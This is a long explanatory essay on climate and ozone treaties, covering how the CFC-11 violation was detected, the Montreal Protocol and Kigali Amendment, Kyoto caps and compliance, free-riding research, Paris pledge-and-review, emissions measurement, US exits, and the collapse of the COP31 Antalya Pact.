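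Suppose the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of a gas and loses 2 percent of it, or 110,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes, people must have emitted 60,000. If it falls by only 37,000 tonnes, they must have emitted 73,000.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported a discrepancy of this kind for CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. After 2012 its concentration in the atmosphere had fallen only half as fast as before. This implied that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking.

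Finding the source took another year. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded spikes in CFC-11 when the wind blew from China. A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used weather models to trace the gas to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That region accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Meanwhile, journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, an environmental group, had found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

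The Chinese government raided factories, destroyed illegal production lines and stepped up testing. In 2019 global emissions fell back to roughly their level before the rise. A UN-backed assessment, described in Axios' *UN report* (2023), found that the rogue emissions had declined significantly since 2018, which put the ozone layer back on course to recover within four decades.

Like a spy satellite, this kind of verification works without the suspected country's consent, so China could not prevent it. It also avoids the trade-off between transparency and security, since an air sample from a South Korean island reveals no military secrets. But the lag was about six years. A nuclear treaty might not survive such a delay, but here the gain from cheating was small and went to companies that the Chinese government had little reason to protect. A government that was cheating deliberately would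 have been harder to stop.

Air samples also measure only the gas that escapes. Most of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years, so a secret factory can produce much more than air samples detect. Scientists can trace emissions only to regions upwind of a monitoring station, and they never found out where much of the increase outside eastern China came from.

These gaps may be growing. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warns that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that when the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, they could not agree on terms for new stations in poorly covered regions. They also discussed an unresolved mismatch between measured atmospheric levels of HFC-23, a very strong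 greenhouse gas, and the emissions that countries report. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly, because the CFCs already in the air will take decades to disappear. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the forecasts from the last full assessment, in 2022. If countries keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. Scientists are due to publish the full 2026 assessment at the end of the year, according to NOAA.

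The ozone hole's size varies each year with the weather. The hole was small in 2025, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of wind kept more cold air in place. NOAA reports that it averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season and could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at the peak they reached in 2000.

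An exemption in the treaty is also slowing the ozone layer's recovery, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Companies may still produce CFCs and similar chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products such as plastics. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay the recovery by up to a decade.

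### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. That October, the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to limit HFCs as well, even though the protocol exists to protect ozone.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out the schedule for cutting HFCs. Industrialised countries began cutting in 2019 and must reach an 85 percent reduction by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut it by 80 percent. A smaller group of developing countries starts in 2028 and must reach 85 percent by 2047. So far 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment, and almost all have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

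The secretariat projects that the cuts will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports an estimate that the earlier phase-out of CFCs, which also trap heat, may avert as much as 1°C by 2050. Barrett calls the Montreal Protocol the best climate agreement so far.

The amendment uses the same incentives as the original treaty, including a ban from 2033 on trading HFCs with countries outside it. The fund is under more strain. Experts advising the members estimated that it needs between $1.28 billion and $1.75 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026). In November the members agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is at most 54 percent of the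 experts' estimate.

### What carbon dioxide lacks

Most countries have much weaker reasons of their own to cut carbon dioxide than to cut ozone-depleting gases. The estimates Sunstein gives show the United States losing from the Kyoto Protocol, which helps explain why it rejected Kyoto after pushing harder than any other country for the ozone treaty.

The companies that made CFCs could also sell the replacements, but coal miners and most oil companies have no comparable substitute to sell. Solar panels and electric cars are now cheap enough to win many customers without a treaty, but every one sold takes business from firms and regions that depend on fossil fuels. Governments therefore have to deal with much of the world economy, rather than some 20 producers with a side business in refrigerants. This difference in scale also makes compensation harder. The Multilateral Fund spends a few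 hundred million dollars a year, while replacing the developing world's power plants, vehicles and furnaces would cost thousands of times as much.

Scientists cannot check carbon dioxide emissions from air measurements as precisely as they can those of ozone-depleting gases, because plants and oceans release and absorb far more carbon dioxide than people emit. But governments can still estimate each other's emissions fairly well from the coal, oil and gas each country burns.

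The trade ban would be the hardest part to copy in a climate treaty. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but can't inspect a steel beam and detect the carbon dioxide emitted in making it. The ozone treaty's members faced the same problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. They considered extending the ban to these goods but decided it was impractical. Barrett also doubts that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty would be credible, or that other countries would accept them as legitimate.

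## The Kyoto Protocol and its binding emissions caps

In December 1997, ten years after the Montreal Protocol on ozone, governments met in Kyoto, Japan, and agreed on binding caps for greenhouse gas emissions. They copied the ozone treaty by limiting rich countries first. But the Kyoto Protocol set no date for developing countries to start cutting emissions, and it did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

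### Caps and tradable permits

Each cap limited a country's emissions of six gases from 2008 to 2012 to a percentage of their 1990 level. Together, the caps would reduce industrialised countries' emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 percent, the United States 7 percent, and Japan and Canada 6 percent each. The EU then divided its cap among its members, so Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 percent while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27 percent.

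Governments haggled over every cap, and some won lenient ones. According to *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference paper, Australia won a cap above its 1990 emissions and a clause that counted land use, which raised its 1990 baseline by nearly 20 percent. Russia could emit as much as it had in 1990, although its economy had since collapsed and its emissions had fallen far below that level. Sunstein concludes that many countries promised little or nothing beyond what economic change had already brought about.

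China and India had no caps, and they could argue that they had done little to cause the problem. Sunstein cites figures showing that the EU and the United States produced 56 percent of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2002, and China 8 percent.

Each capped country received one permit for every tonne it was allowed to emit and could sell any it did not need. Suppose it costs $60 to cut a tonne in Japan and $10 in Poland. If Poland makes the cut and sells Japan a permit for $30, both gain and total emissions stay the same. But if the seller has a spare permit only because its factories closed years ago, Japan emits an extra tonne with no new cut to offset it. Critics called such permits "hot air". Rich countries could also earn credits by paying for projects that reduced emissions in developing countries.

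### A penalty the offender had to accept

In 2001 the members agreed that a country that exceeded its cap would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance in the next period for every excess tonne, and could not sell permits in the meantime. A country with a cap of 100 tonnes that emitted 110 would lose 13 tonnes from its next allowance. Over five years, this amounts to borrowing permits at an interest rate of about 5.4 percent a year.

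However, a country that exceeded its cap could easily avoid the penalty. Each country had to consent to its next cap, so one facing a deduction of 13 units could hold out for a cap of 113 instead of 100. It could also refuse to take part in the next round, or leave the treaty on a year's notice. Under the protocol, any legally binding penalty required an amendment, which would bind only the countries that ratified it. The members never adopted one.

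Thomas Schelling, a Nobel-winning economist who helped develop the theory of arms control, doubted that anyone could enforce national caps. "Who is going to enforce the United States' living within a certain quota?" he asked in 2009, according to Newswise. He thought nobody would propose military force and probably nobody would threaten a boycott, so the system was bound to be voluntary.

Schelling contrasted emissions targets with trade rules. If one country illegally taxes steel imports from another, the injured country can tax imports in return, and a trade tribunal can judge whether the response is fair. A missed emissions target harms every country slightly, so no country has a particular reason to retaliate. In *Climate Change*, Schelling also objected to dividing a worldwide limit into national quotas. Estimates of how much a given rise in carbon dioxide would warm the planet differed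 by a factor of three, so governments could defend very different limits.

The ozone treaty's members had threatened outsiders with a trade ban, but Kyoto's members never tried one.

### What the United States expected to gain

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95–0 against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries in the same period. Even the ozone treaty would have failed the second test, as Sunstein notes, because it gave developing countries a ten-year delay. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. By then, to meet the cap, the US would have had to cut emissions to 25 to 30 percent below the level forecast for 2010.

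Sunstein took estimates of Kyoto's costs and benefits from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table shows these estimates in billions of 1990 dollars. The rows with worldwide trading assume that China, India and other developing countries could also sell permits, and that the total cut in emissions stays the same.

| | Cost | Benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, treaty as agreed | 325 | 12 | −313 |
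| United States, with worldwide permit trading | 91 | 12 | −79 |
| World, treaty as agreed | 217 | 96 | about −120 |
| World, with worldwide permit trading | 59 | 96 | +37 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 4 cents for every dollar it spent on Kyoto, compared with $170 for every dollar it spent on the ozone treaty. If it had made its Kyoto cuts alone, it would have gained nothing measurable.

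The benefits were small partly because the treaty would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The United States also expected to suffer less from warming than most countries. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9 percent of its income and Africa 3.9 percent, but the United States only 0.45 percent and China 0.22 percent, and that Russia would gain. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, therefore had some of the weakest reasons to cut emissions.

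Sunstein calls these numbers speculative, and many later studies put the damage from warming much higher. But American benefits would have had to be 27 times larger to cover the cost of the treaty as agreed, or almost 8 times larger with worldwide emissions trading. A better defence of Kyoto is that the estimates leave out its possible effect on later agreements. Its supporters saw it as a first step and hoped that developing countries would accept caps once rich ones had done so.

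### Canada left and the others complied

The American exit almost kept the protocol from taking effect, because the treaty had to cover 55 percent of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, the other countries could not reach that share unless Russia joined. Russia, which had plenty of spare permits to sell, ratified in 2004, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

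Canada ratified the protocol in 2002 but did little to reduce its emissions. By 2010 they were about 17 percent above the 1990 level, while its target was 6 percent below. In December 2011 a new Conservative majority government announced that Canada would leave, saying that buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect two weeks before the end of the 2008–2012 period, so Canada never faced the penalty for missing its target.

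*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that, of the 36 countries that took part fully, only nine emitted more than their caps allowed. Those nine, which included Japan and Spain, made up the difference with permits and credits from abroad, so all 36 complied.

This perfect record is weak evidence of how much the treaty achieved. Shishlov and colleagues calculate that the members together emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their caps allowed, and attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of that to hot air. Most of the surplus came from the collapse of the Soviet bloc's heavy industry, and much of that collapse happened before anyone had negotiated a cap. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was shallow for the former Soviet bloc countries but deep for Canada, which withdrew, and the United States, which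 never ratified it.

Governments worried that the surplus would also weaken any second round of caps. *Too hot to handle?*, a report by the Dutch government agency PBL for the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, suggested that buyers restrict their own use of surplus permits, which they could do even if Russia objected. In 2012 the EU, Japan, Australia and several others promised not to buy permits carried over from the first period. Buyers could enforce this rule because they only had to refuse to trade.

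In Doha in 2012, members agreed on deeper caps for 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused to accept new caps, and Canada was leaving the protocol. Based on the emissions shares in *Collective Reciprocity*, the countries with first-round caps had produced about 27 percent of the world's emissions in 2005, but those that accepted second-round caps produced only about 13 percent in 2012. The Doha caps legally took effect on 31 December 2020, the day they expired. By then governments had turned to the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target.

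### How much Kyoto reduced emissions

Many members' emissions fell, but the 2008 financial crisis would have reduced them anyway. To isolate Kyoto's effect, researchers have to estimate what members would have emitted without it. They cannot simply compare members with other countries, because members were mostly rich democracies where emissions were already growing slowly or falling.

The synthetic control method compares a member's emissions with those of a weighted mix of countries without caps, chosen so that its combined emissions closely followed the member's before the treaty. Any gap that opens afterwards is an estimate of the treaty's effect. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, applied this method to countries and to American states, and found no significant effect for any major emitter with a cap. The published version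 reports "very little evidence" of a reduction.

Maamoun (2019) used a related method that handles many countries at once, and estimated that members emitted about 7 percent less than they would have without Kyoto. Grunewald and Martínez-Zarzoso (2016), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, also found a reduction. Using data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009, they matched members with similar countries that had no caps and compared how their emissions changed.

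*Collective Reciprocity* shows how much such results depend on the choice of comparison. Its initial estimate is that Kyoto lowered members' emissions by 25 percent of their 1990 level. The effect disappears after accounting for income and democracy, which strongly predict who joined. But the margin of error is about 17 percentage points in either direction, so the result does not rule out a reduction as large as the one Maamoun found.

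The same paper tests its method on the Kigali Amendment and finds that members with strict limits cut their HFC emissions by about 12 percent of the 1990 level. It attributes the cuts to the amendment's trade restrictions and funding, which Kyoto's caps lacked. This explanation is doubtful for the study period, which ends in 2022, because the trade ban does not start until 2033 and the EU had been phasing down HFCs under its own law since 2015.

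Kyoto's effect was small compared with global emissions, even on the favourable estimates. A 7 percent reduction by countries with 27 percent of the world's emissions lowers the total by about 2 percent, and some of the emissions they cut may have moved abroad, to factories that export to members. Between 1990 and 2012, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half, and China's roughly quadrupled. *Yes, it was a success*, Climate Foresight's interview with Maamoun, presents the treaty as the starting point of later climate agreements. That may be its larger achievement, but nobody can measure it in the same way.

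### Whether free-riding explains the record

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that the evidence for free-riding is much weaker than most scholars assume, even though Kyoto looks like a textbook case. If free-riding were the main obstacle, they reason, governments would base their climate policies on what other governments did, and would do little until a treaty restrained free-riders. Using quantitative data, archives and interviews with people close to the decisions, they find that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what others did, with or without such a treaty.

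Several well-known decisions fit their account. Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark began taxing carbon between 1990 and 1992, before any climate treaty was in force. The EU and Japan ratified Kyoto in 2002, the year after the United States rejected it, although its exit meant they would get less in return for their cuts.

Aklin and Mildenberger think conflict within countries explains climate policy better than the actions of other countries do. Climate policy creates winners, such as makers of wind turbines, and losers, such as coal miners, and a country's policy depends on which side has more power. In Australia, a Labor government ratified Kyoto in 2007 and a later one introduced a carbon price in 2012. A conservative government abolished the price in 2014. Canada ratified Kyoto under the Liberals and left under the Conservatives. Changes in government explain the timing of these reversals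 better than anything other countries did.

The Senate's 1997 vote seems to contradict them, since senators explicitly demanded commitments from developing countries. But one of the resolution's two main sponsors, Robert Byrd, represented West Virginia, a coal state. Senators who opposed emissions cuts for domestic reasons could have cited China's lack of a cap as their argument. The vote alone cannot show how many of the 95 senators would have supported a treaty that capped China too.

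Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, object that standard free-rider models make neither of the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger tested. In the ten-country model, for instance, a country that decides alone to abate loses 3.5 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to respond to them. A free-riding country may also still make some cuts. Suppose each tonne a country cuts saves it $5 in climate damage and saves the rest of the world $45. Without a treaty, the country would still make all the cuts that cost less than $5 a tonne, and it would free-ride by refusing those that cost between $5 and $50.

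This objection is sound, so early carbon taxes do not disprove free-riding. It also makes free-riding harder to test, because a government that ignores its neighbours and acts alone may still be free-riding. Aklin and Mildenberger answered with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). As the title indicates, they think supporters of the free-rider model have yet to produce evidence for it.

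In some versions of the model, each extra cut matters less when other countries have already cut a lot, so countries do less when others do more. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds the opposite in climate laws passed by almost 200 countries between 1990 and 2024. If the number of laws passed elsewhere doubled, a country was about 19 percentage points more likely to pass one the following year. In an average year, about a third of countries passed one.

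Melnick also looks at American elections, which suddenly changed what other countries could expect from the United States. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016, other countries did not pass more climate laws to compensate. After Joe Biden's victory in 2020, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points, from an average of around 12 percent.

Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other. When a country invests heavily in clean energy, others have more reason to think the investment is worthwhile, and this can outweigh the temptation to let that country do the work. But Melnick warns that the results for laws are correlations and do not establish causes. Many governments were also preparing new pledges for a UN climate summit in 2021, which could account for some of the rise after Biden's election. A country can also pass many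 laws while cutting few emissions, so the data cannot show whether countries cut as much as they would if they took the benefits to other countries into account.

Voters may also respond to what other countries do. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran three experiments in ten large emitters. They found that a foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy if it was unconditional, but not if it depended on others making cuts too, which is the natural way to bargain with free-riders.

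Domestic conflict seems to explain better when countries joined Kyoto, left it or changed course, while free-riding explains better why so few countries wanted deep caps and why no one punished Canada. Free-riding also affects domestic conflict, because a miner who loses a job to an emissions cap can vote against it, while most of the people it protects live in other countries or are not yet born. Penalties for countries that stay out would reduce what a government gains by free-riding, but they would not give the miner a new job. Cheaper clean energy and money for coal regions might do more to change the miner's vote.

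## The Paris Agreement and its national pledges

In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments turned from Kyoto's caps to national pledges. Each country sets its own target, officially called a nationally determined contribution, and reports on its progress. Diplomats call this pledge and review. Countries do not negotiate one another's targets, and there is no penalty for missing one. Together the members aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Nearly every country joined, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UN Climate Change Conference* (2025) counted 195 parties in late 2025.

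### What a member has to do

A member must submit a new pledge every five years, pursue policies aimed at meeting it, and report its emissions and progress, but it does not have to meet the pledge. The Paris Agreement is therefore a legally binding treaty with no binding limit on any country's emissions. Each pledge should go further than the last, but no official can reject one for being too weak. A committee can follow up when a country fails to submit or report, though the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

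The Obama administration needed this design because it wanted to join without a vote in the Senate, which would probably have rejected a binding target. Hours before governments adopted the agreement, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets, instead of the "should" they had expected. The French hosts had the change to "should" read out in a list of technical corrections, and the United States joined.

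In a non-binding advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that the treaty does not let a country pledge whatever it likes and requires it to make its best efforts to meet its target.

Every five years the members also hold a global stocktake of their collective progress, which does not grade individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call for countries to help triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and to transition away from fossil fuels. Countries were then supposed to use the result in their pledges for 2035.

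Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges. Only 13 met it, and by the end of September 60 had submitted or announced new targets, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. About two-thirds had submitted theirs by October 2026. Countries have thus treated even the treaty's binding requirements as flexible, with no obvious consequences for themselves.

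### How countries count their emissions

No instrument measures a country's total emissions directly. Governments calculate them in an inventory, which multiplies each polluting activity by an emission factor:

emissions = amount of activity × emissions per unit of activity

If a country burns 100 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the country's inventory lists 240 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal. Statisticians make similar calculations for cement, cattle, landfills and other sources.

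Members report their results every two years, with some leeway for poorer countries. Outside experts then check the methods and ask questions. UN Climate Change, the treaty's secretariat, says experts had completed 50 of these reviews by the end of 2025. The reviewers may not judge whether a target is ambitious enough and, unlike nuclear inspectors, they have no power to look for undeclared activity.

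The accuracy of an inventory depends heavily on the gas. In 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel, estimated the margins of error in the table, which are for world totals.

| Source of emissions | Margin of error | Main independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry | ±8% | Fuel production and trade data |
| Methane | ±30% | Satellites and aircraft that detect leaks |
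| Carbon dioxide from land use | ±70% | Satellite images of forests |

Emissions from fossil fuels are the easiest to estimate because companies weigh and sell the fuels, governments tax them, and one country's exports should match another's imports. Errors can still be large. In 2015 China revised its coal statistics, which showed that in some years it had burned up to 17 percent more coal than it had reported. The same year, scientists who tested Chinese coal found that it contained less carbon than the standard factors assumed, and put the country's emissions 14 percent below a widely used estimate. But such errors tend to recur from year to year, so an inventory usually shows the trend in emissions more accurately than their level.

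Air samples can't be used to check countries' reported carbon dioxide emissions as they were for ozone-depleting gases. In 2020, pandemic lockdowns cut fossil emissions by about 5 percent, but the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere still rose about as much as usual, because the effect was smaller than the natural variation in what plants and oceans absorb. Scientists can distinguish fossil carbon from the rest by measuring carbon-14, a radioactive form that has long since decayed in coal and oil, but this requires many more samples than anyone now collects. Satellites can detect the plume from a large power station, but they cannot yet replace a national inventory.

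Independent measurements have found large errors in reported methane emissions. Much of the methane leaks from wells, pipelines and mines, so there are no sales or tax records of it. A 2018 study led by Ramón Alvarez of the Environmental Defense Fund combined measurements from the ground and the air, and found that the American oil and gas industry was emitting about 60 percent more methane than the government estimated. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's energy industry emits about 80 percent more than countries report. Satellites now find large leaks within days and the UN sends out alerts, but in 2025 it said that governments and companies had responded to only 12 percent of the alerts.

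Land use is the hardest to check, partly because governments and scientists disagree about what to count. Forests absorb more carbon when there is more carbon dioxide in the air. Countries may credit themselves with everything their "managed" forests absorb, while most scientific models treat the extra growth as natural. The two approaches differ by around 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about a tenth of all greenhouse gas emissions, even when countries report honestly. Some national figures also look odd. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that, according to Malaysia's figures, the country's trees were absorbing carbon four times as fast as similar forests in Indonesia.

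These weaknesses would matter more if countries faced a penalty for missing their targets. Without one, a government gains little from hiding a large miss, and it would have trouble hiding one on fossil carbon dioxide, which is most of the problem. It can also stop reporting. The United States missed the April 2025 deadline for its annual inventory while it still belonged to both the Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention. The figures became public because the Environmental Defense Fund obtained them through a freedom-of-information request.

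### Emissions ten years on

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual assessment, as summarized in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The figure is in carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Emissions were about 0.1 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, but the margin of error is 5.5 billion tonnes, so it is unclear whether they have peaked. Emissions from burning fossil fuels rose. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while emissions from 124 others rose by a combined 7.2 billion.

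UNEP compares countries' pledges with two emissions pathways. One has a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C. In the other, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That pathway would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which may not be possible.

| Cut in world emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
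|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries meet them in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

The pledges would deliver between a quarter and a third of the cut needed by 2035 for the 1.5°C pathway, and roughly half of that needed for 2°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that they would lead to about 2.6°C of warming this century, and current policies to 2.8°C. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put the pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C and current policies at the same 2.8°C. AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) attributes much of the rise in projected warming under the pledges to the United States. Small changes from one year to the next deserve some caution, because UNEP acknowledged in 2025 that part of that year's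 apparent improvement came from a change in its methods.

### Three American exits

Donald Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice and is now also taking it out of the 1992 convention under which the agreement was adopted.

| Treaty | Notice given | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
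| Climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

The first US exit lasted 107 days. Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and membership resumed on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. The United Nations gave the dates of the later exits in two formal notices to the members, *United States of America* (2025) and *United States of America* (2026). The second exit put the United States alongside Iran, Libya and Yemen as countries outside the agreement, according to Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme.

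Leaving the convention may be harder to undo. A country that withdraws from it also leaves any related protocol, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Only members of the convention can join Paris, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether that approval would still count.

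E&E News' *So long, Paris* (2026) quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying the agreement had "wasted hard-earned taxpayer dollars". Yet Paris did not oblige the United States to meet any target, and Trump could have stayed in and ignored Biden's pledge. Free-riding does not explain the withdrawal well, since a free-rider has no need to leave a treaty that requires so little of its members. The domestic conflict that Aklin and Mildenberger emphasise fits better, because US membership has changed every time the White House has changed parties since 2017.

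UNEP estimated in 2025 that the American withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. But it expected lower emissions elsewhere to outweigh the reversals in American policy over the next few years, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. No other country left the agreement during the first American absence.

### Who blocked the Antalya Pact

The convention's members meet every year at a conference called a COP. They have never agreed on a rule for voting, so they decide by consensus, and any determined group can block a decision. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, can tighten their limits by a two-thirds vote.

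At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, many governments wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Oil exporters and others resisted, and the final text did not include one. The EU objected but let the text pass. The Brazilian hosts promised to write a voluntary roadmap themselves.

The same dispute blocked the main text of COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, which ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without adopting the "Antalya Pact" that its Turkish and Australian leaders had proposed. The draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, called for electricity to supply 35 percent of the energy that consumers use by 2035, and backed capturing carbon dioxide on a huge scale. It did not mention the transition away from fossil fuels (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*).

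Accounts differ on who was responsible. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a coalition of oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia, that blocked any language on fossil fuels. It says more than 130 parties then refused to adopt the draft. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They write for Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries' interests, and rely heavily on unnamed sources. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition, while many developing countries would have accepted the pact even though it was weak on finance. They also say the figure of 130 could not be right, because blocs that together include more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand.

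Other counts are lower. *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'* (Winters and Bittle, 2026) says more than 90 countries objected to the draft. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) counts at least 32 that rejected the final text, including the EU, Britain and some countries especially vulnerable to climate change. The larger numbers may include governments that wanted stronger language but would not have blocked the pact to get it.

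The two main accounts agree that the oil exporters would not accept a text that mentioned fossil fuels and that the EU would not accept one that left them out. Yet the oil exporters had agreed to wording on the transition away from fossil fuels in Dubai in 2023, and the EU had let a text without it pass in Belém. Which side "blocked" the pact therefore depends on whether one takes the Dubai text or the Belém text as the starting point.

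At COP31, many developing countries also complained about slow progress on climate finance and the lack of a decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to warming, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* blames both rich countries, over finance, and oil exporters.

The failure did less damage than headlines about a collapse implied, because the treaty does not require an overall decision and governments adopted many narrower ones. About 80 countries signed up to the electricity target outside the formal talks. Chatterjee and Kung report that members also could not agree on guidance about what a pledge should contain, or on the programme meant to speed up emissions cuts. These disagreements drew less attention but may matter more for pledge and review. Both items go on next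 year's agenda, along with the question of how members take decisions.

### Paris or cheap solar panels

Before Paris, forecasters expected world emissions to rise by 20 to 48 percent by 2035. UN Climate Change calculated in November 2025 that emissions would instead be about 12 percent below the 2019 level if countries carried out their latest pledges. Its head, Simon Stiell, says that without the agreement the world would be heading for up to 5°C of warming and that cooperation has roughly halved this. He is comparing the worst case then with something closer to the middle of the range now. UNEP says projections at the time of Paris were 3 to 3.5°C, so the improvement to 2.8°C under current policies is much smaller than he suggests.

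Actual emissions show the agreement's effect better than pledges do. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), they grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that. Had the old rate continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9 percent, or roughly 5 billion tonnes, higher. But the slowdown had other causes as well. China's boom in heavy industry was ending, and fossil emissions had been almost flat since 2014, before any Paris pledge could have affected them.

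Solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than the most optimistic forecasts. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number made has doubled. World solar capacity grew from about 230 gigawatts at the end of 2015 to more than 2,000 at the end of 2024, a little over three doublings, which at that rate would cut the price by half. Much of the early drop in price came from German subsidies and Chinese factories that predate the agreement, and many buyers now choose solar because it is cheap. Still, governments created part of the later demand, some to meet targets they had announced under Paris.

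Nobody can reliably measure how much of the progress on emissions is due to the Paris Agreement, because almost every country joined at about the same time. With Kyoto, researchers could compare members with countries that had no caps. The influence of Paris is easiest to see in countries' targets. The agreement set the goal of balancing emissions with removals in the second half of the century, and most large emitters later promised to reach net zero by a particular year. It probably contributed more to those promises than to the solar panels that have made some of them affordable.

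### Do voluntary pledges build on each other?

The political scientist Thomas Hale gives the best argument for pledge and review in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020). He thinks the free-rider model misdescribes climate policy in three ways. Cutting emissions often benefits the country that does it, through cleaner air and new industries, for example. Countries differ in how much they want to act, so some will start without waiting for the rest. And early action makes later action cheaper. On this view, a treaty should help willing countries start and give the others regular chances to reconsider. It doesn't need uniform caps or penalties to do this.

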